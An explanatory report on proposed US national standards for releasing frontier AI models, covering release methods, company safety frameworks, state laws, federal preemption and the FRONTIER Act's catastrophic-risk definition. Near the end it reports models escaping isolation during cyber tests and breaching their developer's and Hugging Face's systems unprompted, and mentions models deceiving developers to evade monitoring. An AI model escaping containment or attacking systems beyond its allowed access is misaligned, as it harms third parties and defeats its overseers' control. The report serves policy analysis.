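# US national standards for releasing frontier AI models: defining harm to national security and public discourse

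## What a frontier model release is and what rules apply now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A single model can draft a contract, write software and search other people's software for security holes, so releasing it makes all of those abilities available at once. No federal statute in the United States sets conditions for releasing one. As of December 2026, federal agencies review some models before release under a voluntary framework that the White House has not published, several states have passed their own laws, and Congress is considering competing bills. Much of the debate is about whether a single national standard should replace this arrangement, and whether it should cover only harm to national security or also harm to public discourse.

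The liberal think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so a model can drop out of the category when newer ones surpass it. The group puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. A definition that shifts over time is awkward as a legal test, so drafters of bills often use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written as a power of ten. A developer can work out that number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

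### Three ways to release a model

Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Release means making the model available outside the company that developed it. The usual ways to release a model differ mainly in who gets the weights.

Most leading models reach the public as an online service. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer can keep logs, block a user, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model. The public lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models this way in June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to them.

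A developer can also open the service in stages, first to chosen partners and later to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch for June 26, 2026, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. When a model is good at finding security flaws, the delay gives partners time to repair their own systems before attackers get the same tool.

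The third way is to publish the weights as files for anyone to download. This lets outside researchers study the model directly, and a hospital or a small firm can run it without sending data to anyone. But publication is permanent, because each download is a complete working copy on a machine that the developer does not control, and its owner can copy it again. If the developer later discovers a danger, deleting the original files does not affect the copies. Their owners can also train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A court can order an American company to stop offering a download, but it has no practical way to reach a copy on a laptop abroad. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, so security against theft is part of the same problem.

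A model can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In late July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). A rule that applies only at release would not cover harm done during testing.

### How companies decide

Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what it can do, especially what dangerous things it can do. Some evaluations are sets of questions. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Other evaluations are closer to experiments. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without,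 and the difference between the groups' results estimates uplift, the ability the model adds beyond what other sources provide. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict some functions to vetted customers, and guard the weights against theft. Filters and customer checks work only while the developer runs the model, so publishing the weights removes them. It also lets others tamper with the trained refusals.

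Companies link evaluations to safeguards in written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The evaluation group METR found twelve published policies as of December 2025 and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The typical policy starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model and tests its models against it, usually during training, before deployment and afterward. A model that comes close to the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and the company commits to hold the model back if those safeguards fall short.

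Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

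Companies measure a model's "help" against different baselines, so two companies could test equally dangerous models in good faith and reach opposite decisions. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. This test is laxer in a crowded market, because Meta's model adds nothing unique if a rival has already published one that gives the same help.

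The commitments are also uneven, by METR's count. All twelve policies include safeguards at deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a poorly prompted model can fail a test and look safer than it is.

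Companies sometimes hold back a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new one over safety concerns in late September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, and it can revise the policy later. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

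### Federal policy since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Along with many instructions to agencies, it included two main requirements for companies. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training runs, security measures and safety tests to the government, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Neither requirement obliged companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

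Soon after the order, the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the test results.

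President Trump rescinded the Biden order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the emphasis of federal policy shifted from AI safety toward security, especially cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up the current voluntary review of models with strong cyber capabilities. The administration finished the details in August but had still not released them in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

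There is disagreement over how voluntary the review is. The June order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later effectively turned the program into licensing, because every other developer could see what might happen if it refused. The group is a political opponent of the administration, and it cannot show why OpenAI's executives agreed to delay GPT-5.6. The sequence of dates is consistent with the group's reading, but also with OpenAI having found the request reasonable.

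The most recent addition is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord that Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promise robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It names no penalty, and the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot pointed out in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The companies had already taken or pledged to take some of the promised steps. The text leaves open writing them into law later.

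Congress has passed little legislation on AI. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that members have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in spending or defense bills. None of these laws created broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. Older laws on fraud, computer crime and exports also apply to AI companies, and the Commerce Department used one of them in June, but they were not written for model releases.

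### Who holds power in Washington

CAISI, which does the civilian testing, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The department hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By October it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

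Control over the center appears to be moving to the White House. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Information had earlier reported that three senior officials were moving there to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a Reuters summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect the center to gain attention and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Without published test results, outsiders have little way to tell which is happening.

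The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, leads the classified testing that determines which models fall under the June order, and its benchmark is secret. The Commerce Department administers export controls, the bluntest tool available, and is formally responsible for CAISI. CAISI has the most public record of testing models but has no power to stop one.

Only Congress can turn any of this into a standing legal duty. In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress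 ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They will start again under different leadership. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, when they will chair the committees, set the hearing agendas and be able to issue subpoenas. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised to "rein in Big Tech". The party disagrees about what that means for AI, according to Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to curb the development of superintelligence, while Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, finds the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact". Trump can still veto bills, and he said in September that the government would never stifle the technology. A federal standard is more likely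 than it was a year ago, but it would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### A cyberweapon and a flood of false news

Suppose one user asks a model for a program to break into a water utility's control system. Another asks for four thousand stories, in the style of small-town newspapers, about a truckload of discarded ballots that never existed.

Evaluators can test for the first danger before release by building a mock network and seeing whether the model can break into it. The result does not depend on anyone's politics. It is harder to tell attackers from defenders, because the utility's own security staff might make nearly the same request to find and fix a security hole. The danger grows with the model's skill, so it makes sense to examine the newest models most closely. Delaying release by some weeks also gives defenders time to make repairs.

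A comparable test for the second danger would be close to useless. Nearly any model from the past few years, including those with public weights, can write a passable news story, so holding back the latest one would change little. The harm from the ballot stories depends mostly on factors outside the model: whether the event took place, whether readers take the website for a real newspaper, how many copies go out and who pays for them. A novelist or a teacher of media literacy might want the same text. Refusing the right requests would require judging the truth or purpose of political speech. If the government wrote the safeguard, officials would be making that judgment about speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly.

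Companies' own policies already reflect the difference. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, and two, from Google DeepMind and Nvidia, cover manipulation. Government review of political content could itself distort public debate. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration with private control over release dates could secretly demand changes in what a model says as a condition of approval.

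## Arguments for a single national standard and its effect on state law

People who call for a national standard want all frontier developers to meet a common standard instead of each writing its own, and they want the federal government to set it instead of the states. The reasons for these two positions are different, and a person can hold the first without the second. For example, someone who finds the company policies too weak might be content with the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

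### Why developers should share a standard

Suppose a developer finds during testing that its new model is dangerously good at writing malware, and that a reliable safeguard will take two months to build. The delay costs sales, and the company gets little in return because the safeguard mostly protects strangers and few customers will pay extra for that. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the careful company has lost business and the public is hardly any safer. A rule that binds both companies removes the rival's advantage. This reasoning assumes that safeguards are costly and that rivals are close behind, since a company with a lead of several years could delay its release without losing many sales.

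Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, thinks competition is already weakening developers' safety commitments. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years, with no outside rule to prevent it. These revisions alone do not prove that competition caused them, because a company can have good reasons to revise a policy, such as better evidence about a risk. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is clearer evidence of competitive pressure, because a rival's release can loosen it.

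An American standard would ease the pressure American developers put on one another, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A careful American developer could still lose customers to a Chinese model.

Another argument for a national standard appeals to democracy. Tests can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they cannot settle whether the model's benefits justify that risk. Most of the people who would bear the risk have no say in a company's decision to release it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances.

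OpenAI's proposal does not go as far as that principle. Federal evaluators would test the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, but the developer would still decide whether to release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. ARI wants the government to have a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a deployment in the most serious cases, which seems closer to what OpenAI's premise implies. OpenAI is cautious because it thinks a new institution should build expertise and credibility before it takes on more duties. That is a fair concern about an agency with $10 million a year, but it supports delaying the power rather than ruling it out.

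The companies that a standard would bind know the most about the technology, and they are also helping to write the standard. All three leading developers have published blueprints for federal legislation. They could capture the process by supporting rules that are too expensive for new competitors to follow, or rules so weak that they require only what the large companies already do.

Bills address the danger to newcomers by exempting them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duty to publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor applies only to a frontier developer that, over the past 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Very few startups would meet either test.

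Weak rules are harder to guard against. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared six state bills with European and voluntary frameworks. It found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. CSIS treats this as useful experimentation, but industry capture would produce the same pattern. The record on audits is mixed. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois then required audits, and OpenAI now asks Congress to do the same.

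A common standard can also be set too early. A mistake in a statute affects every company until the legislature acts again, whereas a mistake in a company's own policy affects only that company, and others may notice it. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, appeared in Biden's 2023 order and is still the dividing line in state laws and federal bills three years later. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise it by regulation but not lower it. If better training methods gave dangerous abilities to models trained with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The bill is more flexible about safety frameworks, because the department would have to review their minimum requirements every year.

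### Why the standard should be federal

A model that a company releases in San Francisco is available in Ohio the same day, and a criminal in Ohio can use it against a hospital in Maine. Each state therefore has the wrong incentives. California gets jobs and taxes from its AI companies but would suffer only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so it might regulate too lightly. A state without an AI industry might regulate too heavily, because other states would bear most of the economic burden.

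The theory is sound, but it does not describe the first few years of state lawmaking very well. California, where several of the leading developers have their headquarters, was the first state to enact a frontier safety law. A law in one large state can also protect people elsewhere, because when California makes a developer publish its safety framework, people in Ohio can read it too. The complaint then becomes that Californians are making rules for a national product while people in Ohio cannot vote in California.

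The case for federal testing is stronger. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, evaluators may need details that governments keep secret. OpenAI points to the federal government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, and to its ability to coordinate with other countries. No state has these. But states are not trying to run such tests. Their frontier laws mainly require companies to publish policies and report incidents, and officials don't need a security clearance to check whether a company has published a document. Such a state law could operate alongside a federal testing program.

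Relying on federal oversight alone would also concentrate power. An administration could use it to punish a company or let it lapse. CAISI has already stopped publishing its safety reports, but California's publication duty applies regardless. If Congress displaced the California law and a later administration lost interest in enforcing the federal one, the public could lose both sources of information. ARI wants penalties that do not depend on "political whims", and even OpenAI warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper" for evaluations.

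The FRONTIER Act offers a partial safeguard: state attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and could sue to enforce the federal rules. But under the provisions on independent verification, a state could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a later federal case would suspend a state case already under way. The state case could resume if a court dismissed the federal one without resolving the merits, but a slow federal case could still delay a state that wanted to act quickly.

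Displacing state law would also deprive the country of a source of evidence. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement of this kind in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Illinois is now trying mandatory audits, while California and New York leave them optional. It may be possible to compare the results in a few years.

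OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states develop and refine a legal framework, Congress adopts it for the whole country, and federal law then preempts state laws on the same risks. Under the proposal, preemption would apply only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, and states could still legislate on matters such as child protection and electricity. This approach makes good use of what states have learned so far, but Congress can use it only once for any given subject, because states may no longer experiment in that area after preemption. Congress would then need another source of lessons about frontier safety, where the technology changes fastest.

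ARI also accepts some preemption, but on stricter terms. It argues that a federal law should displace no state frontier law unless it meets minimum conditions, including mandatory standards and real evaluation before release. A law that meets them should displace only state rules on the specific tasks that Congress has taken over. Courts should resolve any doubt in favor of the states, and a company that complies with the federal rules should get no immunity from lawsuits. Both positions accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law, and they disagree mainly about how strong it has to be.

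### How much the state laws differ

The remaining argument for federal rules is cost. Companies and some members of Congress complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with fifty sets of state rules. Whether the complaint is right depends on how much the state rules differ.

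Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier AI safety. Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose information about new models when they release them, and report serious safety incidents. They address the same kind of disaster, one involving dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The table draws on CSIS and on *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

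| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Heavier duties for large developers | Yes, above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, with a revenue test | Yes, with a revenue test |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Mandatory for large developers |
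| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership and business filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

Despite these differences, a developer could satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule in each row. It would hire an auditor, report incidents within 72 hours (or 24 in a Californian emergency), keep its filings current in New York and Illinois, and give employees a way to report problems. None of these steps would breach another state's law. The extra cost is probably small for a company that can pay to train a frontier model. OpenAI, which would save money if the differences disappeared, describes the three laws as an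 emerging consensus.

State laws could diverge further. Michigan and Massachusetts have been considering frontier AI bills, and only Michigan's includes mandatory audits. New York's law allows for further regulations, which could make it less like California's. Even identical wording can lead to different results when officials in three states each decide whether the same event was a critical safety incident. A future state law could also include a requirement like SB 1047's shutdown provision, which a developer could not easily satisfy in one state alone.

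Most of the current variation among state AI laws is outside frontier safety. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, on subjects that include chatbots and automated employment decisions. A business that uses AI in many states has good reason to complain about this variation. But a federal law that displaced only frontier safety rules would leave nearly all of it in place, and one that displaced the other rules too would remove protections unrelated to catastrophe. The argument about compliance costs is therefore strongest for broad preemption, which Congress has already rejected.

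### Floors, ceilings and the president's order

When federal and state law conflict, the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can decide how much to let states regulate. It can set a floor, as it did with the minimum wage. Employers everywhere must pay at least the federal amount, and a state may require more. Congress can also set a ceiling, as it did with airline fares, which states may not regulate even to protect passengers better than federal law does.

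Whether a federal AI law is a floor or a ceiling for state law could determine how soon a government learns of an accident. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a critical incident. A company would still have to tell Illinois within 72 hours if the law were a floor, but Illinois would have to accept the 15-day deadline if it were a ceiling.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws without setting a federal rule in their place. A provision in that year's budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict AI. A compromise later reduced the period to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. By November Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

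In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

The order cannot displace a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies issue under those statutes can override state law. An executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's own officials. The president can use one to tell the Justice Department to sue California, but the department has to find a legal basis for its case in existing law.

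The department's grounds for challenging a frontier safety law are not very strong. It could argue that SB 53 conflicts with a federal statute, but Congress has passed no statute on releasing frontier models. It could also argue that the law burdens interstate commerce too much, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. SB 53 treats Californian developers the same as others, which makes it easier to defend than a law favoring local companies. A free-speech challenge is also possible, and its strength would depend on what a particular law makes a company say.

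The threat to states' federal funding has limits too. Congress sets the conditions on most federal grants, and an agency can add its own only where the statute gives it discretion. Even if a state lost a grant, its AI law would remain in force.

The task force's best-known step has been to support xAI's suit against Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems, not frontier safety. Even if the suit succeeds, the court would strike down only that law, for reasons specific to it. In July 2026 the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were still trying to preempt SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already overridden them.

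In March 2026, the White House also went back to Congress with its National Policy Framework, a short set of recommendations for a federal AI law. One of its seven parts calls for preempting "cumbersome" state laws. CSIS reads the framework as a request for light national rules that would displace existing and future state rules.

### What the bills in Congress would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan attempt at such a law on June 4, 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from adopting or enforcing a law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still apply general laws and regulate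 how companies offer and use AI once it is on the market.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave the state frontier laws alone, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect those laws more than any others. The Forum's reading fits the wording better, because SB 53 and its counterparts regulate how developers manage risk while they build a model. It is still hard to tell exactly which state laws would survive. A law on how companies offer chatbots to children probably would, but it might not if it required a company to retrain the model or test it before release.

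Critics objected to the whole bargain. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing. The draft did set a ceiling for frontier safety, but it offered something in return, since it would have required licensed outside verifiers to examine large developers every six months, which no state requires. The ban on state powers would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, which would have limited the damage if the federal rules turned out badly.

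Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft in about seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in late July. Section 9 no longer applies to model development in general. It lists three "covered subject areas" in which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- disclosure of how a developer manages and tests for catastrophic risk
- outside audits, certification and verification of that work
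- reporting of safety and security incidents to a government

Outside these areas, section 9 keeps four kinds of state power. States may enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They may regulate businesses and people who use AI, such as through consumer protection or privacy law, as long as they do not impose duties on developers about training, testing or releasing models. They may protect minors from harm caused by AI systems, and they may set rules for AI that state governments buy or use. Whistleblower protection is not on the list of covered subjects, so California's protections would probably survive. That could matter because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

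The narrowing won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the July bill, according to a release published by Capitol Releases. In another release there, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date."

But section 9 sets a ceiling on state law within its three subjects, and unlike the clause in the June draft, it has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law section 9 targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether section 9 covers a state law that merely repeats a federal duty, since such a law arguably adds no new obligation. That argument would do little to protect Illinois's rules if they went further than the federal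 duty.

The ceiling could also leave gaps, because the federal and state laws define large developers differently. Under SB 53, a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years is a large developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. Its spending is too low to make it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, so it would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an audit. Section 9 would stop California from requiring the framework. The federal rules for large developers would cover a company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending, but California's would not. The federal test may well be the better measure of who can build a dangerous model, but a state could not correct it if it proved wrong.

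The bill also limits state law outside Section 9. It would make licensed verifiers immune from state lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have thought no one would take on the work without this protection. But a family could not sue a verifier under ordinary state negligence law for carelessly approving a dangerous company's safeguards.

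On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Congress could meet the main objections to section 9 by making it a minimum standard, which would let states keep any stricter rules.

Someone would then have to decide which rule is stricter, and this can be difficult. For example, Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft allowed more time than New York or Illinois for reporting a critical incident, but also counted some incidents in which no one had been hurt, which the state laws did not. The state rules were therefore stricter about time but looser about what a company had to report. A court could let both rules operate, with a separate deadline for each kind of incident, but the company would again have to follow two sets of rules.

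A floor would set common minimum national standards and could come with federal testing, and together these would address most of the arguments about competition and classified knowledge. A floor would do less for companies that want one set of rules, and it would not give the White House the preemption it asked for in March. The July version, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no vote on it. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored that version, which includes the ceiling. A bill with a floor would need to keep some of those Republicans, or win over others, to have much chance of surviving a veto.

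## Defining harm to national security

Most of the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The safety frameworks and outside assessments are meant to manage that risk, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model if the risk became imminent. Most of the bill's duties would not apply to harm outside the definition, even if that harm were severe.

### What counts as a catastrophe

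The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, which Representative Trahan has since revised, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

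- gives help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition covers risk, so it can apply before anyone gets hurt. But someone has to predict the harm, and the bill sets no minimum probability. A developer and a regulator could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster is "material".

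The definition covers risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so it applies even to models that a company has not released. Including storage also brings in the theft of weights. A material contribution from the model is enough, so the definition can cover the many plausible attacks in which a person would do much of the work.

The bill applies its thresholds for deaths and property damage separately, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

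Suppose a criminal group gets a model to write malware using unpublished techniques, and the malware destroys $1.2 billion worth of data and equipment at a shipping company. The definition covers this because it is one incident, the loss is above $1 billion, and the model gave non-public help with a cyber weapon. The incident counts even though people directed the attack, because the condition about human oversight applies only to attacks and crimes that the model carries out itself.

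The answer would be less certain if the $1.2 billion were mostly lost business. The bill counts intangible property, which probably includes data, but it excludes "the loss of value of equity", so a fall in the company's share price would not count. It does not mention lost sales or wages. An attack on a hospital or a payment system can do most of its damage by stopping work, and lawyers would argue about how much of that is a loss of property. A definition based on disruption to critical infrastructure would avoid this problem, though it would still need a threshold for disruption.

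Suppose that 400 criminals each use the same model to steal $5 million from a different company. Together they take $2 billion, but the definition does not cover them because no single theft comes close to the threshold. One argument for this limit is that police, insurers and ordinary lawsuits can deal with a $5 million theft, and a law that added up every crime committed with a popular product would eventually cover cars and telephones. On the other hand, a model with millions of users is likely to cause moderate harm to many separate victims, and all of it would follow from the developer's single decision to release the model. The bill also does not define "single incident." If one self-spreading program had robbed all 400 companies overnight, a court might well treat the $2 billion loss as a single incident.

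A third case involves the bill's exclusion for information that people can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. If a model repeats a page from a published toxicology textbook and a poisoner uses it, the risk does not count, regardless of the number of deaths. That seems right, since anyone could have read the same page in a library. A harder example is a model that reads thirty published papers, picks out the parts that matter and corrects the user's mistakes. Every fact is public, but the combined advice is not available anywhere in a similar form, so the exclusion probably does not apply. Nor should it, because this kind of tailoring is a large part of what a model can add.

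The words "other than a foundation model" also prevent a problem with Meta's "uniquely enable" test, under which one company's release can excuse the next. But the weapons clause has its own condition, that the assistance "is not publicly available", which omits those words. A developer could argue that help from any downloadable model is already public, so the weapons clause does not apply. Congress could close this gap by adding the same words to that condition.

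The bill also excludes lawful federal government activity, such as military use, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Some large harms fall outside all the listed causes. If people use a model to write the messages for a $2 billion fraud, there is no weapon, humans are in charge and nobody has lost control of the model. Accidents may not count either. If a hospital's AI agent gives 60 patients the wrong dose, the comparison with human crimes may not cover it, because a person who did that by mistake would not usually be guilty of murder or assault. Laws on fraud and medical safety already apply to such cases, and the sponsors may have left these cases out on purpose.

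An incident revealed by OpenAI and Anthropic's disclosures in July shows how the definition treats a model that escapes its developer's control. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Two of the listed causes fit, because the models evaded control and apparently carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the losses were apparently far below $1 billion, so the incident was not a catastrophe under the bill. Whether it revealed a catastrophic risk depends on how likely a worse escape is.

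The bill covers such events under a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report. Loss of control and theft of model weights both count, with no minimum level of harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But the reporting duty does not itself require developers to prevent an escape. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, sought to add containment language to the bill after the incident.

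### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

A model can pose a catastrophic risk and still be acceptable under the bill. Licensed verifiers would have to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to "outweigh" its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

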